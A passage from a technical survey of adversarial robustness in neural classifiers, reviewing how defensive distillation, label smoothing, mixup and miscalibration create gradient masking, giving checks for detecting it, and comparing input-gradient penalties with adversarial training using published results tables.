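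Papernot and McDaniel (2016), two of the defence's inventors, reported a further success in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a note dated 19 July 2016. They attacked MNIST networks with FGSM, the single-step attack, using a budget of 0.3. The attack fooled the ordinary network 88.03% of the time and the network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

Stronger attacks showed that adversarial examples still existed. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation that lifts a chosen class's logit above all the others. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on both distilled and undistilled networks. The table gives the average distance from the original image to an adversarial example classified as a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

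| Measure of distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Maximum norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On distilled MNIST networks, the average maximum-norm distance to an adversarial example was 0.18, and 0.25 for the hardest wrong class. Both are within the budget of 0.3, so FGSM was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

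Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no value is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean and maximum-norm distances rose by about 80%. Still, a maximum-norm distance of 0.023 is only about 6 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness, and part of the increase may come from chance differences between training runs.

The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature. When Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the success of the original attack fell quickly as T rose, as the inventors had reported. But the average distance that the stronger attack needed was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore disabled the original attack but left the decision boundary about where it was.

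Logit scale doesn't explain every failed attack. FGSM remained ineffective after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. A version of the pixel attack that uses logits instead of probabilities also failed. They attribute this to the larger logits, but the attack would select the same pixels if all the logits grew by the same factor. Distillation must therefore also change the logits in some other way, and an evaluation that corrects only their scale can still overestimate robustness.

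### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

The same illusion can arise without distillation, and from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They divided the trained model's logits by a very small number to make an overconfident version, and by a very large number to make an underconfident one. All three versions predict the same class for every text, so they are equally easy to fool.

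Four standard attacks, which replace words or alter characters, gave a different impression. The table shows accuracy under attack. For the rows marked "calibrated" and "searched", the researchers attacked a copy of the model with rescaled logits, then tested the resulting texts on the unmodified model.

| Version | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
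| Overconfident | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, calibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Underconfident | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident, calibrated | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Underconfident, searched | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

For the calibrated copies, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean validation data. This removed the apparent robustness of the overconfident version. The fitting failed for the underconfident version, whose average confidence stayed at about 50%. They then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often, which brought accuracy back to roughly the original level.

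Some of these attacks use no gradients. They change each word in turn, measure how far the probability of the predicted class moves, and start with the words that move it most. Extreme confidence disturbs this ranking too. For PWWS and TextFooler, the word rankings from the overconfident version had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.29, respectively, with those from the original.

Rounding is a likely cause. The underconfident version had an average confidence of 50.00007%, and 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. Only about a dozen values fit between 0.5 and that confidence, which means many words will appear to have the same effect.

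A developer can also create an overconfident model by accident. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the weight gradient to a fixed length at every training step, average confidence rose from 97.1% to almost 100%, while clean accuracy stayed near 89%. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 20.4% to 53.0%, but fell to 21.4% after calibration. For one form of adversarial training that includes this rescaling, calibration lowered accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1%. Another form, without the rescaling, scored 26.7% both before and after calibration, so its smaller gain over ordinary training didn't depend on the scale of the logits.

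Part of the benefit of a high training temperature may be real. Raina and colleagues trained one classifier at T = 200 without distillation and compared it with another trained at T = 1. After calibration, accuracy under PWWS was 31.5% for the T = 200 model and 21.4% for the T = 1 model. The three other attacks were also less successful against the T = 200 model, though its clean accuracy was one point lower. They suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of the two classes further apart, which makes the prediction harder to change. But a larger logit gap helps only if the slopes don't grow with it, and they didn't measure the slopes. They also used ordinary calibration, not the temperature search, so some of the gain could still be masking.

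### Checks, in order

A developer who finds that a model resists an attack can test the result in four steps. The first two take little extra work because they keep the gradient-based attack and change only what it differentiates.

**1. Recalibrating the logits.** A developer can fit a temperature on clean validation data, attack a copy of the model with its logits rescaled, and test the adversarial inputs on the original model. If robust accuracy drops, the logit scale had been hindering the first attack, and the developer should keep the lower figure. If accuracy doesn't drop, the fit may have failed, as it did for the underconfident text classifier. The developer should therefore check that the copy's confidence is close to its accuracy and repeat the attack at several temperatures above and below the fitted one.

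**2. Attack with a loss that doesn't depend on the logit scale.** The logit margin is the simplest choice. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the size of its gradient but not the direction, so an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps. AutoAttack, the set of attacks mentioned in the previous section, also uses a loss whose value stays the same:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

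Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −2/3 whether the logits are 3, 1 and 0 or 300, 100 and 0. The loss is positive when the network misclassifies the image. With only two classes there is no third logit, so the developer has to use the margin.

If attacks using this loss give a much lower robust accuracy than attacks using cross-entropy, the softmax was masking the gradients. If the two accuracies are similar, saturation is probably not why the attacks fail. The defence could still be masking gradients in other ways, such as by making them random or including a processing step with no useful derivative.

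**3. Attacks that don't use the model's gradients are another test.** AutoAttack includes one that makes random changes to the input and keeps those that reduce the logit margin. Such an attack should use logits where possible, because Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence also interferes with attacks that use probabilities.

Another kind of attack creates adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transfers them to the defended one. Examples that barely cross the first network's boundary often fail on a second, so Carlini and Wagner required the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a set margin. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred once the margin reached 20. On a network distilled at T = 100, the attack needed a margin of 40 to succeed every time.

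An attacker with access to the model's gradients has more information, so the gradient-based attack should do at least as well as either alternative. If it does worse, the model's gradients are probably misleading. This happened with the overconfident, adversarially trained text classifier. Its accuracy was 66.7% when DeepWordBug attacked it directly and 48.5% on examples transferred from an ordinary model, but attacking a calibrated copy reduced accuracy to 22.9%. Transferred examples can reveal masking but not its full extent, and their failure to fool a model is weak evidence of robustness.

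**4. Raising the budget should reduce accuracy to zero.** Robust accuracy under a competent attack should never rise with the budget, and it should be zero once a maximum-norm budget covers the full pixel range. Even a budget of half the range lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier's accuracy to the share of the most common class, or 10% for ten equally common classes.

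If the curve rises or levels off well above these values, the attack is failing, as it did on the ballot networks in the previous section. A curve that falls to zero is less conclusive, because a poor attack may succeed at enormous budgets and still miss examples at small ones. The developer should also run an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation and compare the distances with the curve. For the distilled MNIST networks, this comparison would have revealed the examples that FGSM missed.

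An evaluation should report, for each budget, the share of images that the model classified correctly under every attack. This share is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

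## Robustness after soft-target training without adversarial examples

Like defensive distillation, label smoothing and mixup raise accuracy under weak attacks, but when researchers trained networks on ordinary images and attacked them harder, almost none of the gain remained. Adding Gaussian noise during training seems to help more. Robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog is a separate question, because corruptions aren't chosen to make the model fail.

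### The case for label smoothing

In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019), Goibert and Dohmatob presented label smoothing as a defence that requires almost no extra computation. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their attacks included FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. The table gives accuracy for ordinary label smoothing. Attack budgets are in the maximum norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives accuracy for networks trained on three-step PGD examples.

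| Network and attack | Budget | Hard labels | Smoothing 0.005 | Smoothing 0.1 | Smoothing 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST LeNet, FGSM | 0.2 | 49.8% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 65.6% | 95.2% |
| MNIST LeNet, BIM | 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 39.8% | 94.0% |
| MNIST LeNet, BIM | 0.4 | 0% | 81.5% | 68.9% | 16.5% | 49.8% |
| SVHN LeNet, BIM | 0.05 | 11.7% | 37.1% | 42.1% | 32.2% | 41.9% |
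| SVHN LeNet, BIM | 0.2 | 0% | 36.2% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, FGSM | 0.05 | 9.0% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 38.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, BIM | 0.05 | 0.3% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 23.0% | – |

Some of these accuracies are suspiciously high. On MNIST, changing the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.995 appears to raise accuracy at a budget of 0.4 from 0% to 81.5%, well above that of adversarial training. Doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers this network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, and quadrupling it on SVHN lowers the corresponding network's accuracy by 0.9 points. When accuracy falls this little as the budget grows, the attack has usually stopped working.

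Their other two attacks, DeepFool and the one by Carlini and Wagner, search for a small successful perturbation and have no fixed budget, so accuracy under them is hard to interpret without knowing how large the perturbations were. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 1.5% with hard labels to 15.9% at a smoothing value of 0.4, but according to a footnote in the paper, the attack ran for too few iterations and more would have broken the networks. Under DeepFool, accuracy on SVHN fell from 3.1% with hard labels to 0.7% at a smoothing value of 0.1, which conflicts with the paper's claim that smoothing always improves robustness.

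### Adding Gaussian noise

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, also from 2019, proposed a replacement for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues started from the ratio of the logit margin to the norm of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. They observed that adversarial training shrinks both, but the gradient norm much more, and asked whether shrinking the logits directly would have the same effect.

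Label smoothing alone did not improve robustness. On MNIST, the margin fell enough to cancel the benefit of the smaller gradient, and robustness got slightly worse. Under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, smoothed networks scored 0% at every smoothing value tested without noise (0.2, 0.75 and 0.95). This makes the high BIM scores on MNIST even harder to believe, although the two groups used different networks.

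Adding Gaussian noise to the training images changed the results. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy under the same attack was 11.8% for noise alone and 76.8% for noise with a smoothing value of 0.2. The best smoothed network reached 83.6% after two million training steps, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the effect of combining label smoothing with noise to where the training loss applies. Smoothing alone constrains the network only at the training images, while an attacker moves images in directions the data don't cover. Adding noisy copies applies the same soft targets to points around each image, so a network that fits them has to be flat in many more directions.

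The CIFAR-10 experiments used a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and much stronger smoothing than usual. The table compares the resulting networks with an adversarially trained one, and gives noise as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |
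| Smoothing 0.8, noise 30 | 90.23% | 74.68% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Smoothing 0.95, noise 20 | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| Smoothing 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |

None of the smoothed networks matches adversarial training under PGD when judged by the more successful attack, because the 53.93% in the fourth row drops to 40.68% when the attack uses logits. The claim to beat adversarial training therefore depends on logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits.

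They tested that claim further on one logit-squeezed network. Nine random restarts reduced its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack only from 52.3% to 49.9%. Increasing the logit attack from 20 steps to 1,000 reduced accuracy from 49.7% to 40.9%, below the adversarially trained network's result at 20 steps. On CIFAR-100, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 200 reduced accuracy by 4.9 points for a squeezed network and 0.6 points for an adversarially trained one. The squeezed network was still more accurate (26.0% against 16.5%), but the adversarially trained network had been trained on weak two-step examples.

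They ran none of these longer attacks on the smoothed networks. One smoothed network, with a smoothing value of 0.9, scored 33.9% under 20-step PGD but 2.0% under FGSM. PGD can reach every image that FGSM can, so either PGD missed adversarial images that FGSM found or one of the figures is wrong.

They also report that smoothing with noise achieved over 73% accuracy under transferred attacks, compared with 64% for adversarial training. The adversarial examples came from a public adversarially trained network. Its gradients may resemble those of another adversarially trained network more than those of a smoothed one, which would make the comparison unfair to adversarial training.

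Training with noise and label smoothing probably produces some real robustness, since ordinary networks score close to 0% under the same attacks. It is unclear how much, but 43% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy of the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks in the table.

### What stronger attacks left

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu and colleagues examined label smoothing without noise. They trained a 34-layer WideResNet with a smoothing value of 0.9, which gives the correct class a target of 0.19 and each of the other nine classes 0.09. They chose this value because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. Smoothing had a clear effect only above 0.3, so even the apparent robustness doesn't extend to the usual value of 0.1.

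The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit margin as loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

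MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class in each restart. APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size as it runs. ODI begins each restart from a point chosen to make the network's outputs vary. ODI found an adversarial example within the 8/255 budget for all but 0.15% of the test images, so the decision boundary lies within that distance of almost every image.

The PGD results already contained a warning. The step size was twice the budget divided by the number of steps, so the 20-step attack took smaller steps than the 10-step attack, and it was less effective. This change made little difference against adversarially trained networks.

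Attacking the logit margin made almost no difference, so a saturated softmax can't be the explanation. At this smoothing value, the best logit gap is only about 0.75. A developer who checked for masking only by changing the loss would have missed it in this network, but examples transferred from an ordinary network would have revealed it.

The attack's starting point had the largest effect on measured accuracy. Under Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.8% when the search began at the original image and 8.5% when it began at a black one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.1% and 42.1%, respectively. Fu and colleagues conclude that smoothing traps attacks in poor local solutions near the original image, but say they don't know why. They consider one earlier suggestion, "imbalanced gradients", too simple. According to that suggestion,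 one of the two logits in the margin dominates the margin's gradient and steers the attack in the wrong direction.

They still recommend label smoothing where a quick, low level of defence is enough. The transfer result is evidence against this recommendation. An attacker with no access to the smoothed network can fool it on over 90% of images by training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and running PGD on that network.

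Later work found the same illusion of robustness in adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a deliberately flawed method that uses label smoothing to mask gradients. Networks trained this way look more robust under PGD and keep high clean accuracy.

### Mixup against one step and ten

In their 2017 mixup experiments on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks made on the network itself and attacks transferred from a second ordinary 101-layer network. The table gives accuracies converted from their error rates.

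| Attack, budget of 4 per pixel | Hard labels | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the network itself | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten steps on the network itself | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, transferred | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten steps, transferred | 42.7% | 59.1% |

When the attack targets the network itself, mixup's advantage almost disappears after ten steps. Against transferred attacks, mixup keeps an advantage of 11 to 16 points, but the source network shared its architecture and training with the hard-label target, so the examples suited that target better. Ten-step transferred attacks damaged the mixup network less than one-step attacks did, probably because the extra steps fitted the examples more closely to the source network. The result shows that a mixup network has different weak points from an ordinary network, and this difference helps only against an attacker who doesn't know about the mixup.

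### A smooth transition and a distant boundary

Many arguments for soft labels rely on the idea that the probability changes gradually from one class to the next. The width of that transition is separate from the position of its middle. In the earlier classifier with one input, the probability of class 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.44 with hard labels and 1.49 with label smoothing. Label smoothing makes the transition more than three times as wide, but the middle stays at zero, so an attacker starting at $x = 1$ has to move the input the same distance to change the predicted class.

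Mixup's training targets place the boundary between two classes halfway between a photograph of each, but only on the line that joins the photographs. Suppose two ImageNet photographs differ by 0.3 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance between them is 116, so the midpoint is 58 from each. With a budget of 4/255, the ten-step attack can move a photograph by at most 6.1, yet it fooled the mixup network 99.6% of the time. The boundary was therefore usually almost ten times closer in some other direction.

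Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing pushes the boundary into sparse regions, with a wider margin on each side, because it penalises both overconfident and badly wrong predictions. But for linear classifiers on separable data, hard labels already lead to the widest possible margin, and the earlier example with two cats and two dogs showed that smoothing can narrow it.

In an example with two classes and Gaussian features, adversarial label smoothing, which moves probability to the class with the lowest logit, put more weight on the most informative features than the Bayes classifier did. It also did better under attack than the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible accuracy on clean data. However, the smoothed loss in this example is a convex function of the logit margin. For a given average margin, the expected loss is lowest when the margin varies least, and the Bayes classifier's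 weights already point in the direction that minimises this variation. Smoothing therefore can't change the best direction. The different weights may have come from incomplete training, since the first gradient step from zero weights also favours the most informative features.

### The preference for low-variance features

Smoothing and mixup can move the boundary when a classifier has several features to choose from. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) study linear classifiers for two classes. One group of features hardly varies within a class, like a fixed background, and another varies more but separates the classes better, like the object itself. They compare the classifiers that minimise each loss:

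- With hard labels and weight decay, which penalises large weights, at least half of the squared norm of the weights falls on the high-variance features. The same holds for the maximum-margin classifier.
- With label smoothing or mixup, the weight on the high-variance features shrinks towards zero as the variance of the other group does.

The reason is the clustering effect described earlier. With soft targets, the loss is lowest at a particular logit value, so a feature that makes the logits vary within a class raises the loss. Hard-label training doesn't penalize a feature for sometimes producing a very large margin.

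Suppose that background brightness is 0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog, while a shape feature is 0.2 or 0.4 for cats and −0.2 or −0.4 for dogs. The maximum-margin classifier weights shape ten times as heavily as background. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is minimized when every image has a logit margin of 2.94. A linear classifier can achieve this only by giving background a weight of 147 and shape a weight of zero. The smoothed classifier therefore labels a cat on a dog's background as a dog, while the maximum-margin classifier still labels it as a cat.

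The same preference for low-variance features helps if the features swap roles. If the animal's shape is constant and the background varies, the smoothed classifier correctly classifies a cat on an unusual background, while the maximum-margin classifier gets it wrong. Whether the preference helps or harms depends on whether the low-variance feature defines the class or is an artifact of data collection.

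Against an attacker, the size of a feature matters as well. Goibert and Dohmatob derive the most robust linear classifier for independent Gaussian features whose class averages are $\mu_j$ and $-\mu_j$. With a maximum-norm budget of $\eta$, its weights are proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j| - \eta,\, 0)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$. Low variance increases the weight, but a feature whose average is within the budget gets none, because an attacker can reverse it. In the cat and dog example, a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is enough to reverse the background feature. Every image would fool the smoothed classifier, while the maximum-margin one would withstand any change below 0.18.

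These theorems describe the minimum of the loss. A real training run may stop long before a weight reaches 147, and weight decay would penalise so large a weight. For nonlinear models, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the variance of the model's outputs sets a lower limit on both soft-label losses. But they also trained networks on image benchmarks with added false cues, including backgrounds that matched the class. Networks trained with label smoothing or mixup failed to generalise at every usual setting, whereas networks trained on hard labels with weight decay generalised.

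### Common corruptions

Noise, blur and fog don't depend on the model, so a network can handle them better without its nearest decision boundary moving farther from the input. In the CIFAR-10-C results from Hu and colleagues given earlier, mixup raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3.7 points. NoisyMix did far better, but it was equally accurate with weak and strong mixing, so mixing strength can't explain most of its lead.

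Label smoothing has shown less benefit. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained networks with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change of contrast, to each training image. They compared hard labels and ordinary smoothing with adaptive smoothing, which gives softer labels to more heavily transformed images. The idea is that a confident label is misleading when the transformation has destroyed part of the object.

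The table gives accuracy averaged over 19 kinds of corruption, five severities and five training runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 87.12% | 62.55% | 31.02% |
| Smoothing 0.1 | 86.91% | 63.31% | 32.56% |
| Adaptive, at least 0.7 on the correct class | 86.93% | 62.35% | 30.38% |
| Adaptive, down to chance | 85.37% | 60.01% | 26.42% |

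Ordinary smoothing made little difference on CIFAR. Its gain of 1.5 points on TinyImageNet may be real, but it is smaller than the two standard deviations combined. The losses in the last row are larger than the combined standard deviations on all three datasets. On TinyImageNet, the most aggressive smoothing lost 4.6 points on corrupted images but only 1.5 on clean ones.

Adaptive smoothing improved clean accuracy when training used a single type of transformation. As Siedel and colleagues added more types, the gains disappeared and then reversed, most clearly on corrupted images. Adaptive smoothing also worked well with random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, and allowed larger areas to be erased. The researchers recommend it only when a few similar transformations dominate the training data.

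### Evidence by method and perturbation

The ratings reflect how many datasets and training runs support a result and how thoroughly the researchers attacked the model. A dash means none of the experiments above tested that combination.

| Training | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack | Transferred attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Higher accuracy on several datasets, largely from masking (moderate) | No lasting gain; 0.15% on CIFAR-10 under the best attack (strong for this network) | Low accuracy, 8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD (moderate) | Little or no change (moderate; all with TrivialAugment) |
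| Label smoothing with Gaussian noise | Large gain on CIFAR-10 (moderate) | Some gain, at most 43% on CIFAR-10 (weak; no long attacks or restarts) | Gain on CIFAR-10 (weak; source may favour it) | – |
| Mixup | Gain on ImageNet (moderate; one network) | Almost no gain (moderate; one network, ten steps) | Gain on ImageNet (weak; source favours it) | Gain of up to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 (weak; one seed) |
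| NoisyMix, stronger mixing | – | – | – | No gain on CIFAR-10, 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 (weak; one seed) |
| Adaptive smoothing with TrivialAugment | – | – | – | No clear gain, and a loss when labels are very soft (moderate; five runs) |

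## Penalising the input gradient directly

If soft labels reduce input gradients, they do so as a side effect of limiting the logits. A developer can instead add the size of the input gradient to the training loss. Networks trained this way have kept about half or more of their accuracy under attacks that reduce the accuracy of soft-label networks to almost zero.

### From an attack to a penalty

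By the earlier first-order estimate, an attacker with a budget of ε can raise the hard-label loss $\ell$ by ε times the matching norm of its input gradient. If the slope of the loss changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the error in this estimate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}C\epsilon^2$, so for any perturbation δ within the budget

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q + \tfrac{1}{2}C\epsilon^2$$

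Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images. Dropping the curvature term gives an approximation that needs only the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q$$

With λ = ε, this is the first-order estimate of the worst loss within the budget. A common variant squares the norm, which puts more weight on images where the loss is steepest. Finlay and Oberman derive it by letting the attacker make a change of any size, with a penalty that grows with the square of its length. Mixup's expansion contains a similar squared term, but only for directions towards other training images.

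### Where curvature breaks the bound

The curvature term can be much larger than the gradient term. In the earlier two-point example, the hard-label classifier with slope 10 has a loss gradient of only 0.00045 at $x = 1$. For a budget of 0.9, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.0004, but the actual rise is 0.31. Including the curvature term gives a valid bound, but with $C = 25$ the bound is 10.1, which is too high to be useful. For the smoothed classifier, the estimate is 0.13, the actual rise is 0.51 and the full bound is 1.0.

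In the same example, the loss gradient at $x = 1$ is $w(1-p)$, which shrinks as the slope $w$ increases beyond about 1.3, so steeper logits then lower the penalty. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by saturating its softmax, which would mask its gradients without making it harder to fool.

Penalising the slopes of the logits would close this loophole. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalises the Jacobian of the network's outputs instead of the loss gradient. But a network can also lower a penalty on logit slopes by shrinking its margins, so small gradients alone don't guarantee robustness. According to Finlay and Oberman, a large margin, a small gradient and a small error in the linear approximation are together sufficient.

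### Double backpropagation

To train with the penalty, the program has to find out how the weights affect the input gradient. Drucker and LeCun introduced a method for this in 1991, called double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. It has three steps:

1. Run the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get the input gradient, keeping a record of the calculation.
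3. Add the penalty to the loss and backpropagate through both earlier steps to the weights.

The last step requires second derivatives, which take extra time and memory and which some software doesn't support for every operation.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this method as a defence in 2017, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a dataset of letter images. They also trained defensively distilled networks at T = 50. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it.

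Penalised networks resisted FGSM examples transferred from other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbation budget exceeded the 0.3 used in adversarial training. Distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse. When FGSM attacked a distilled network directly, it usually left MNIST images unchanged because the gradient had vanished. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong class, the gradient no longer vanished and the network was vulnerable again. A saturated softmax would produce this behaviour, since the residual for a wrong target class is close to −1.

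The penalised networks apparently did not use the saturation loophole, because they still gave the other classes small but nonzero probabilities. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that these networks seemed vulnerable to attackers with full access to the model. Their accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, so the results are weak evidence of robustness.

They also combined the penalty with soft labels by penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy against a distilled network's probabilities. This worked about as well as using hard labels in the penalty.

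### The finite-difference shortcut

Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives by measuring how much the loss changes over a short step. For a Euclidean penalty, the program computes the input gradient and divides it by its length to get a direction $d$. It then moves the image a distance $h = 0.01$ in that direction and estimates the squared gradient norm as

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\big[\,\ell(x + h\,d) - \ell(x)\,\big]^2$$ The program treats $d$ as a constant, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For maximum-norm attacks, $d$ is the sign of each gradient entry divided by the square root of the number of input values. The penalty is then proportional to the squared change in the loss after a very small FGSM step. Because the step has a nonzero length, it also penalises some of the curvature that the exact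 gradient misses.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under their combined set of attacks, with budgets in the maximum norm.

| Training | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
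| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

The best adversarially trained network leads by 1.7 points at 2/255 and by 12.7 points at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better at both budgets, which understates the gap at 8/255. The λ = 1 network has 7.3 points more clean accuracy than the network trained for the larger budget.

On ImageNet, a squared Euclidean penalty with λ = 1 increased the average distance to an adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75. But under a maximum-norm attack of 8/255, the top-5 error was still 95.9%.

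### ImageNet without adversarial examples

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues brought the penalty closer to adversarial training. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on clean images only, using double backpropagation with an $\ell_1$ penalty. They weighted the loss by 0.8 and its first-order rise for a budget of 4/255 by 1.2, which gives the same balance as equal weights with a budget of 6/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

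| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch. The standard training recipe included mixup and label smoothing, so the ordinary network's score of 0% at 1/255 is further evidence that soft labels provide little protection on their own. They may still have helped the penalty work by discouraging saturated outputs, but the experiment didn't test this.

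Curvature probably explains part of the remaining gap to adversarial training. On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average Euclidean gradient norm, 0.31. As an attack moved the images, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. The penalty applies only at the clean images, while adversarial training also trains the network on the images an attack produces.

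The result passes several checks for gradient masking. Accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD and 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, so the direct attack was stronger, as it should be when gradients aren't masked. Doubling the iterations in most of AutoAttack's attacks increased their success by only 0.02 points, and accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran all these tests themselves. They released their code and models, but an independent re-evaluation is hard to find.

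On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalised network scored 39.60% under AutoAttack and the adversarially trained one scored 42.05%. The gap is small, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, with a clean accuracy of only 69.81%. The larger adversarially trained network that Fu and colleagues tested did better on both clean and attacked images.

### Why smooth activations matter

The ImageNet result depended on the activation function. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU is also smooth. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function by swapping activations in a ResNet-50 while keeping the training recipe the same. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

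| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

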